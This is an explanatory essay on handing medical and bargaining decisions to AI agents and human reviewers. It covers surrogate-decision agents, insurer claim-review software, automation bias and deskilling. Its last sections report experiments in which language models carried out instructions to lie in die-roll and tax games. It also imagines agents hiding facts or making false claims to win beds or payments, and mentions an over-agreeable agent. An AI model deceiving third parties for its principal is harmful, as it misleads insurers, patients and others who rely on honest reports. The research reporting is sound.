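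The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret. The agent may have helped people see what they really wanted, as it did for the woman who said it gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". It may also have talked them into something. Another participant complained that the agent was "very agreeable" and should have challenged him more. For an unconscious patient, the lower figure is the better guide, since she can't read the agent's reasons and change her mind.

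One participant's reasons would be especially hard for a predictor to guess. She had lost her husband, and she chose CPR in most of the scenarios, although she thought it wasn't very effective, because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried, so that they wouldn't feel guilty. An agent would have to know this reason to represent her properly. It would probably refuse CPR for her if it looked only at her opinion of the treatment, and if it recorded only her choice, it would keep requesting CPR even if her children were begging the doctors to stop, when her reason would no longer apply.

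Human surrogates can fail even when they know what the patient wants. One man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor something else. Six of the 15 participants couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them. In *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, told Asia Research News that for a growing number of people the choice is "AI versus nothing, or a stranger who has never met them". An agent that is right three times in four looks much better for these people than for a patient with a devoted daughter.

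Participants disagreed about how much authority the agent should have. One preferred it to her doctors and thought it might be better than relatives who would want to keep her alive no matter what. Another agreed with it in four of the five scenarios but still thought a bot couldn't decide about life support. Sim and colleagues favour an agent that argues for the patient's wishes without replacing human judgement.

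The researchers admit that their simplified scenarios may have influenced people's answers, and that describing the agent as personalised may have made people trust it more. Each person took part in only one session, so the study can't show whether the agent would still represent them five years later.

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, considers what happens if a patient formally appoints a chatbot to make her medical decisions once she can't. It discusses both a personal AI companion and a chatbot with no training on the patient's values. Such a chatbot has little basis for deciding as she would have. But people appoint husbands and wives who will guess wrong about a third of the time, and those spouses still have authority because the patient appointed them. A patient who wanted to spare her children the decision might reasonably give a chatbot the same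 authority, provided she knew how it would decide. The essay raises concerns about bias, consent and the family's trust, and calls for the law to clarify such an agent's status.

### Why agreement isn't proof

Agreement between two agents can be as misleading as agreement between a person and an agent. For *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) built robots that negotiate according to their users' ethical preferences. Each user grades how much priority to give people who are injured, elderly, pregnant and so on, with separate grades for airports and hospitals. If two robots helping different people need the same lift, they take turns making offers, which can reveal something about their users' conditions. A robot gives way if its own user's grades favour letting the other person go first.

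The robots reached agreement in 35 of 45 pairings in the airport (77.8 per cent) and 33 of 45 in the hospital (73.3 per cent), in under a second on average. Both settings paired the same ten users. Each pairing was run four times, making 180 runs per setting, but repeating a pairing never changed the result.

One pairing was Alice, a pregnant athlete with an injured leg, and Bob, a retired teacher with health problems. Neither robot gave way at the airport. In the hospital, Bob's robot let Alice go first because his hospital profile favoured people who were injured or had medical needs.

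The rate of agreement mostly reflects how compatible the ten users' preferences were, so a high rate doesn't show that the robots represented anyone faithfully. A robot that always gave way would reach agreement every time, however much its user needed the lift. Failing to agree can also be the faithful result, as it was for Alice and Bob at the airport, where neither profile favoured giving way.

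Every result matched the outcome Memon and colleagues expected, but they had invented the ten users, written their profiles and worked out the expected outcomes from those same profiles. The experiment therefore shows that the program applies a profile correctly, but not that a profile captures what a real person would want. They acknowledge that they had no profiles from real users. The program also weighs moral preferences instead of treating them as vetoes, so it could trade away some of a patient's independence even if the patient refuses to lose any.

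A fair test of a medical agent would use real patients and record their choices before they saw the agent's. It would report results separately for patients who disagree with the majority, because a simple population rule already does well on everyone else. It would also record patients' reasons, since an agent that gets the right answer for the wrong reason is likely to fail when the patient's circumstances change.

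## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

An agent that misjudges what a patient wants may do no harm if somebody notices in time. Hospitals, insurers and governments often promise that a person will check what the software proposes. Some laws require this check, although the researcher Ben Green argues that people can't do the job these laws give them. Whether reviewers can catch errors depends a good deal on how their employers set up the work.

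### What a reviewer needs

Suppose Frank is recovering in the aged-care centre and his insurer's software recommends that it stop paying after 14 days. A nurse who works for the insurer has to approve the recommendation before it takes effect. She can protect Frank only if she has five things:

- **Time.** She can read his file and think about it before the next case arrives.
- **Information.** She can see the facts behind the recommendation and facts that the software may have missed, such as a wound that is still open.
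- **Competence.** She knows enough about fractures and diabetes to recognise that 14 days is too short.
- **Authority.** She can extend the stay herself.
- **No penalty for disagreeing.** Extending it doesn't count against her at her next appraisal.

Meeting one of these five conditions doesn't make up for missing another, whereas a good price could make up for poor safety in the formula used to choose Frank's bed. An expert with an hour to spare can't help Frank if she can't change the decision. If each condition held independently in 80 per cent of cases, all five would hold in only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The real figure would probably be higher, because an employer that neglects one condition is likely to neglect others in the same cases. A nurse who signs without the power to change anything also risks becoming a moral crumple zone.

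Even a well-placed reviewer sometimes overturns a correct decision. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 refusals, and she catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones but also reverses 5 per cent of the right ones. If 100 of the refusals are wrong, she corrects 80 and introduces 45 new mistakes, so the total number of mistakes falls from 100 to 65. If only 20 are wrong, she corrects 16 and introduces 49, so the total rises from 20 to 53. At these rates, her review reduces mistakes only when more than about 6 per cent of the proposed refusals are wrong.

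That calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing care is five times as bad as wrongly paying for it, human review is worthwhile once about 1.2 per cent of refusals are wrong. Better software therefore weakens the case for review, but much more slowly where a missed error does serious harm.

### What experiments with clinicians found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three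 of the six recommendations.

Doctors who saw only sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 21. If the two groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the second group scored about 62 per cent on the flawed ones. On that assumption, the machine's errors lowered their scores on those cases by more than a quarter, but the doctors still scored too well to have been simply copying it.

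The doctors were in a fairly good position to catch errors. They had the facts of each case, relevant training and full authority over their answers, and no employer wanted them to agree with the software. But no real patient depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice and sometimes under time pressure. In 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Overall, the experts did significantly better with the AI advice, so an employer that looked only at average performance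 could overlook the cases in which the advice introduced an error.

The most encouraging result comes from *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case independently, and the program then showed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians using conventional resources. Showing disagreements in this way to any reviewer seems sensible.

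But the AI scored 90 per cent by itself. The difference from the clinicians' scores wasn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the clinicians worsened the AI's results, but it gives no sign that they improved them either. The clinicians and the AI had read the same written case, so the clinicians had little to add except skill. A reviewer who has examined the patient, or who phones someone who has, can contribute facts the software lacks. An insurer's reviewer often can't, because she works from the same file as the software.

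### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which it would pay. When the two didn't match, the system passed the claim to a Cigna doctor to refuse. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

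At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, while five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. The doctors could sign refusals in batches without opening the files, so the average doesn't mean that they looked at every claim. They were presumably competent and may have had the authority to approve a claim, but neither helps a patient whose file they didn't open.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests. It also said that the review took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. This fairly corrects the impression that PxDx kept patients from seeing a doctor, but a patient who has already had the test may have to pay for it. Cigna also didn't explain in its reply what the doctor's signature added, since 1.2 seconds isn't long enough to exercise medical judgement on a claim that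 needs it. If matching codes is enough to settle a claim, Cigna could say openly that software refuses it and make the refusal easy to challenge.

A lawsuit over PxDx, still in progress, alleges that doctors could refuse claims in batches at about one a second. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, describes the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

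### UnitedHealth's predicted length of stay

nH Predict raises a harder problem, because UnitedHealth's staff could have had plenty of time and still felt unable to disagree with it. The program, which comes from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home with rehabilitation. According to Potter, it compares each patient with about six million others. UnitedHealth began using it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019.

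A prediction like this can be useful because if the knee patient's family learns on the first day that people like her usually go home after 16 days, they have time to fit a stair rail. The prediction becomes dangerous when someone treats the typical stay as the right stay for her, since many of the patients in the database must have needed longer than the average.

The health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the program projected, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each employee's average, an employee could let one patient stay three days longer, but would have to make up most of that time by sending others home early. Employees would then risk discipline for correcting the program's errors,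 which is the purpose of review. A target also gives the company misleading evidence about its software, because stays that employees shorten to match the projection make it look accurate.

UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict doesn't decide coverage. It describes the tool as a guide for telling families and care providers what a patient may need, and says it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This could be true of the formal procedure even if employees felt bound by the tool's prediction. It could also be true in practice, if the medical directors who sign refusals reach their own view and the target affected only the coordinators who plan a patient's discharge.

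Critics of the program most often quote a "90 per cent error rate". The figure comes from the lawsuit described below, which alleges that about 90 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Eighteen mistakes are worth investigating, but, as with Medicare Advantage appeals in general, they reveal little about the refusals that nobody challenged. They also don't show whether the program or its human reviewers made the mistakes.

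### What the Lokken case has established

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter recounts that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families sued in November 2023. They want to represent UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage members nationwide, but the court hasn't yet decided whether they may.

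UnitedHealth Group denies any liability, but its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that Lokken had the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that the company didn't cover the care he received after its refusal.

The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the question is whether the company kept to that statement when it allegedly used AI.

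This is narrower than the question of whether the refusals were medically right. UnitedHealth could win even if many patients went home too soon, as long as its doctors really made the decisions, and it could lose over medically sound refusals if they didn't. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) applies the same logic to damages, arguing that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a claims review that nH Predict had replaced.

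A doctor's name on each refusal might satisfy the plan documents if they are read literally, so the outcome may depend on what the doctors and coordinators could actually do. UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict replaced the company's medical directors in the named patients' cases. The court refused, and on 9 March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much broader evidence, which bears on all five conditions.

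| Condition | Evidence that UnitedHealth must provide |
|---|---|
| Time | Names and contact details of the medical directors and care coordinators who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients |
| Information | Policies for assessing claims for care in skilled nursing facilities, going back to January 2017 |
| Competence | Training materials, and the names of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict |
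| Authority | Documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to supplant doctors' decisions, and on how its AI Review Board oversaw the program |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Records on the performance, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 |

The names don't show how long anyone spent on a case, but the plaintiffs' lawyers can ask the people named. The court settled on a sample of 300 patients because UnitedHealth said that thousands of employees had taken part in such decisions.

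The company can withhold the program's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines. The plaintiffs may therefore find out whether employees could overrule nH Predict, but not be able to check how good its predictions were. That limit makes sense in a contract dispute about who made the decisions, but a regulator checking whether patients were safe would need both kinds of information.

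The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The court treated this as a reason to allow access to documents from before and after the change. It did not rule that the program caused the increase, which could also have come from new policies or staff. The court said only that the parties could argue later about whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions at all.

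The evidence has been delayed. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial documents* (2026) reported that UnitedHealth missed the first deadline of 30 March and got another month, saying some of the records went back nearly nine years. In May the court allowed a further extension, which the plaintiffs didn't oppose.

On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In the same ruling, it gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps. A schedule set in May, which may now change, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent all members and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Three years after the lawsuit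 began, no court has ruled on whether nH Predict denied anyone care.

An ordinary patient could never find out this much about the person who reviewed her case. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, call for more openness about how AI tools approve and refuse claims. Information about the human reviewers would be just as useful, such as how many cases each handles per hour and how often each overrules the software.

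### Medicare's pilot

The United States government is running a large experiment with human review. Traditional Medicare, the government-run insurance for older people, had rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 it began requiring it in six states under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot covers 41 types of service that officials consider prone to fraud or waste, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Steroid injections for back pain are the most common. The list also includes keyhole surgery for knee arthritis and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, as Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) reported.

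A different technology company handles the requests in each state. Its software may approve a request at once, but a licensed clinician must review any possible refusal. According to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, a doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it as often as she likes, and each time she can ask to discuss it with a clinical reviewer. If she treats the patient without requesting approval first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

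Having clinicians check only the refusals is a reasonable way to use scarce staff. It protects patients from wrongful refusals, the mistake they would mind most, and obviously suitable treatments don't have to wait for a person's approval. But the company may not notice a wrong approval, which wastes money and may expose a patient to an injection that won't help.

On paper, the reviewer has competence and authority, and she can get information the software lacked by talking to the patient's doctor. The rules are less reassuring about penalties, because her employer earns money when Medicare doesn't pay.

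### What a refusal is worth to the company

The companies receive a percentage of the savings that CMS attributes to their reviews. National Law Review explains that CMS calculates these savings by multiplying the number of unpaid requests by the average amount Medicare used to pay for the service in that region. The Medicare contractors that normally process claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing from a refusal.

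One safeguard is that a company earns nothing for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request and gets it approved within 120 days. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, reports that a company also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and that CMS reduces the pay of companies with poor quality scores. CMS also audits decisions. According to official questions and answers posted by Warren County, New Jersey, inappropriate refusals will lead to financial penalties.

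How well these rules work depends on how often patients and doctors challenge a wrong refusal. Suppose, using invented figures, that an injection costs Medicare $800 and the company's share is 10 per cent, so each refusal that stands earns it $80. If doctors get 90 per cent of wrong refusals overturned, each wrong refusal earns the company $8 on average, which hardly matters. If they get only 20 per cent overturned, the average is $64, and a clinician who catches the mistake spends time on a correction that loses her employer that amount.

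Audits could remove the incentive if they were frequent or carried large penalties. If auditors examined one refusal in twenty and always recognised a wrong one, the penalty would have to exceed $1,280 to outweigh a gain of $64. Even if no company would make this calculation, it can increase refusals without telling anyone to refuse more, by giving its clinicians less time for each case or by tuning the software to flag more requests.

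The formula has one advantage for patients, in that it gives a company no direct reason to make the forms as discouraging as possible. CMS counts requests that Medicare didn't pay for, so the company earns nothing when the forms deter a doctor from making a request. However, a tiresome process may also deter doctors from resubmitting.

### The pilot's first results

The companies struggled with much simpler tasks than judging medical need. CMS wrote to four of the six between January and March, and a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made the letters public. According to Hanson's account of the letters, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. In Arizona, the company had sent no decision letters at all. The Ohio company missed the extended date for opening its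 online portal. In Washington, CMS complained of blank or incomplete letters and of "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance.

The New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed a rushed start and said the trouble was technical and hadn't affected its clinical reviews. The reviewers' judgement may have been unaffected, but a good review can still be of no use if the letter is blank, because the patient's doctor doesn't know what to correct before resubmitting.

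The delays also affected patients. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, cited by Hanson, approval alone took four to eight weeks, whereas patients used to have the whole procedure within about two. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", while federal officials defended prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that about 1,000 pages of government records include reports of harm to patients. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which published the article, opposes the government in the lawsuit, and complaints can't show how common the harm was. Similarly, the count of 5,944 refusals in the headline of *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New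 AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) doesn't show how many were wrong.

The best evidence so far is a study in the medical journal JAMA, which used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over the two years before the pilot and its first six months. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 per cent compared with the trend elsewhere, and the other services in the pilot fell by about 20 per cent. Services that officials had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which makes it likely that prior authorization caused the drop.

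The effect on injections shrank from about 21 per cent in the first quarter to about 9 per cent in the second, while the effect on the other services shrank only from 21 to 18 per cent. Michael Barnett, a doctor who worked on the study, thinks doctors may be adapting quickly, and wonders whether the extra work is justified if it barely changes who gets care.

Delay could explain part of the pattern. For every 100 injections doctors would normally have given in a quarter, they gave about 79 in the first quarter and 91 in the second. Some of the 91 may have been weeks late. But if every injection missing from the first quarter had only been delayed, the second-quarter figure should have risen above 100 as the backlog cleared. By the end of June, about 30 of every 200 expected injections hadn't happened, because patients were still waiting, had been refused or had never asked.

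Hannah Neprash, who led the study, says it can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. So it also can't show how well the reviewers do their job. Care would drop whether they carefully stopped only useless injections or carelessly signed whatever the software proposed.

### How to find out whether reviewers are any use

The rate at which reviewers agree with the software has the same weakness. Suppose a reviewer accepts 97 per cent of the software's proposed refusals. She may be catching every mistake if 3 per cent of those refusals are wrong, but she is missing at least seven in ten if 10 per cent are wrong. Utah's prescription pilots rely heavily on such agreement rates.

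Planting errors would distinguish between the two possibilities. Airports already test baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. CMS could similarly insert fictitious requests that plainly meet Medicare's criteria, attach a recommendation to refuse each one, and count how many the clinicians approve. It would also need to insert requests for which the recommendation to refuse is correct, because otherwise a reviewer who approved everything would get a perfect score.

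Someone outside the company would have to run the test, and the reviewers couldn't be told which requests were fictitious. With 200 planted errors, a true catch rate of 60 per cent would usually produce a result between about 53 and 67 per cent, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful reviewer from one who merely signs off on the machine's decisions. If the clinicians did badly, CMS could give half of them twice as long for each case and test them all again. If those given more time still missed the errors, CMS would have to look at what reviewers see on their screens, or at what happens to those who approve too often.

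## Does delegating decisions weaken human judgement?

Testing a reviewer with planted errors can measure how well she works today, but not how well she will work after five years of approving a machine's proposals. Critics of delegation often treat three claims about its possible effects over that time as one: that people lose skills they no longer practise, stop noticing moral questions, and behave worse when a machine acts for them. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a discharge nurse might stay excellent at judging whether Frank is fit to leave hospital and still let an agent exaggerate his frailty to an insurer. Researchers have measured skill in clinics and conduct in experiments, but the claim that people stop noticing moral questions rests mostly on argument.

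### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera. Growths called adenomas can turn into cancer, so a standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The study mainly compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

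Doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

The study can't establish that the software caused the fall, because nobody chose at random which doctors would start using it, and other things changed over the same months. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. The patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained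 after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

Chance may have contributed too. The centre with the highest rate beforehand, almost 40 per cent, had the largest fall, and an unusually good three months would probably have been followed by more ordinary ones anyway.

Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had any software. Yet a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that such software raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else lowered detection that winter.

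### A different result from Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so the percentages in the table aren't directly comparable between countries.

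| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | Without it, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after they stopped using the software. The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had it, but their later results were about the same as at the start, after adjusting for which doctor did each examination.

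This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors' final rate runs from about 23 to 31 per cent, so the study could have missed a five-point drop. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without the software, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the software is gone.

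In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection without software held steady. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a "reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years gives doctors plenty of time to improve for other reasons. Evidence from elsewhere in medicine is limited. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one.

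None of this research concerns negotiation. Spotting a growth on a screen depends on attention, and a doctor may search less carefully when she expects software to mark it. Judging whether a diabetic patient can safely leave the ward takes knowledge, which probably fades more slowly. The bigger danger there may be to newcomers. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) distinguishes deskilling, which is losing an ability, from "never-skilling", which is failing to develop it because of reliance on software. A nurse who arranged transfers for ten years before the agent arrived can recognise a bad one, but a replacement who has only ever approved the agent's proposals may not.

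### Moral judgement as a skill

Factory machines deskilled machinists and artisans by making their knowledge less valuable, but they also created a need for new skills in engineering and office work. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2015) argued that information technology could affect moral skills in a similar way, using automated weapons, new media and social robots as examples.

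Her argument depends on a view, going back to Aristotle, that good judgement is more like playing an instrument than knowing a rule. People learn to recognise what a situation requires by dealing with many of them, getting some wrong and living with the results. Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. If a hospital's agent settles every conflict between a patient's wishes and the demand for beds, the staff get no practice at settling them.

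Vallor didn't claim this decline was inevitable. She thought technology could also build moral skills, but that market and cultural forces weren't pushing it in that direction. An agent could, for example, show a junior nurse the three hardest transfers of the week and ask what she would have done. But a hospital that bought the agent to save staff time has little reason to pay for that.

The argument applies much better to professionals than to patients. Frank may choose a rehabilitation bed once in his life, so he has no skill at it to lose. A discharge nurse does it every day, and others rely on her when the agent is wrong. It is less clear that she would lose her general moral judgement, since she would still practise it on colleagues, relatives and frightened patients. How far moral skill carries over from one kind of decision to another is an empirical question, and Vallor's paper,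 a philosophical argument, doesn't measure it.

### Failing to see the moral question

Someone with good judgement won't use it if she doesn't notice that anything needs judging. Psychologists call this ethical fading. In *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, written before AI agents were common, Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019) argued that negotiators sometimes act against their own values without realising it, because they don't see the ethical side of what they are doing.

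People who delegate work to software agents may also delegate decisions without noticing. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents and draws out their implications for programmers. When a coding agent adds a feature, it may also decide how long to keep people's personal data. The programmer who approves the change sees only code, so perhaps nobody consciously made that decision. The paper recommends naming the kinds of choice that an agent must refer to a person, and having the agent list every choice the task didn't specify.

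The same could happen with Frank's transfer. A screen that shows a price, a ward and an Internet connection makes the decision look like a hotel booking. Even a nurse who cares a great deal about infection may not think of it. Weizenbaum had a similar fear, that people would come to treat moral questions as technical ones, but here the layout of a screen is enough to cause this.

Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested any of their recommendations with programming teams. They also quote a 2026 paper by Weirup and colleagues on negotiation chatbots, which suggests that people may watch their own behaviour less closely with a chatbot because they worry less about being judged. This mechanism is plausible, but it differs from fading, because a person who lies more freely when nobody is judging her still notices that she is lying.

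### Dishonesty under vague instructions

The evidence on conduct is much stronger, because researchers could assign people at random. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Each participant saw ten rolls and could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

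| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By telling the program which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing honest or dishonest examples to train it on | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how easily people can avoid admitting to themselves that they asked for a lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has plainly asked for one, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine.

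The bottom row looks more damning than it is, because the 85 per cent includes people who moved the dial by a single notch. The dial had seven settings, and every one except full accuracy counted as cheating. But the main results also held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers. The fall from 95 to 75 per cent, which they hadn't expected, occurred even though participants had to spell out each lie.

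The experiments don't show whether people had stopped noticing the moral question. If the explanation that people avoid admitting things to themselves is right, they had noticed the question well enough to avoid putting it into words. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern in the answers.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. They described about a quarter of their instructions in the die-roll game as asking for some cheating, and they didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than humans. In a tax game, where the tax went to the Red Cross, they intended machines to declare 83 per cent of their income and human agents 85 per cent.

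The human and AI agents differed far more. When told to cheat outright, human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, although obeying would have earned them money. The models obeyed about 60 per cent of the time in the tax game and 95 per cent in the die-roll game. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Developers have since replaced all four with much stronger models, so the exact rates are out of date. In the die-roll game, three of the four still mostly obeyed after a general reminder about fairness. In the tax game, the same reminder made all but Llama mostly honest when it came at the end of the user's instructions. An explicit ban on the particular lie, placed in that same position, worked best in both games.

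Delegation doesn't always make people less considerate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that it increased prosocial behaviour in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that delegation "does not crowd out social preferences", but this refers to people facing a language model, who were about as generous when a partner had chosen to delegate as when chance had put the model there. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the partner would instruct the model.

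### What "get the best deal" asks for

A patient or hospital that tells an agent only to "get the best deal" sets a goal and leaves the method open, much as the dial did. When participants could use their own words, most asked for honesty, so the results do not show that 85 per cent of such patients want their agents to lie. Frank may only mean that he would like to pay less. But his instruction allows both honest and dishonest ways of doing so and does not mention honesty, whereas the dial at least had the word "accuracy" at one end.

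Suppose the aged-care centre gives priority to patients with no one at home. Frank's agent could fail to mention his sister, and he would get the bed without having decided to deceive anyone. A hospital's agent requesting payment from an insurer could claim that physiotherapy had failed when no one had tried it. The manager would see only that approvals had gone up, and would have little reason to ask why. Köbis and colleagues mention a real program of this sort that engaged in unlawful price fixing and was marketed to landlords as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price".

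Obedient agents would add to the problem even if people became no less honest. Suppose a hospital's staff write 1,000 instructions and 100 of them ask for a plain lie. At the rates in the experiments, human agents would tell 25 to 40 of those lies and the models 60 to 95. If software made requests so easy that the hospital sent three times as many, the models would tell 180 to 285 lies. A billing clerk who feared for her job might obey more often than the participants did, which would narrow the gap between humans and models.

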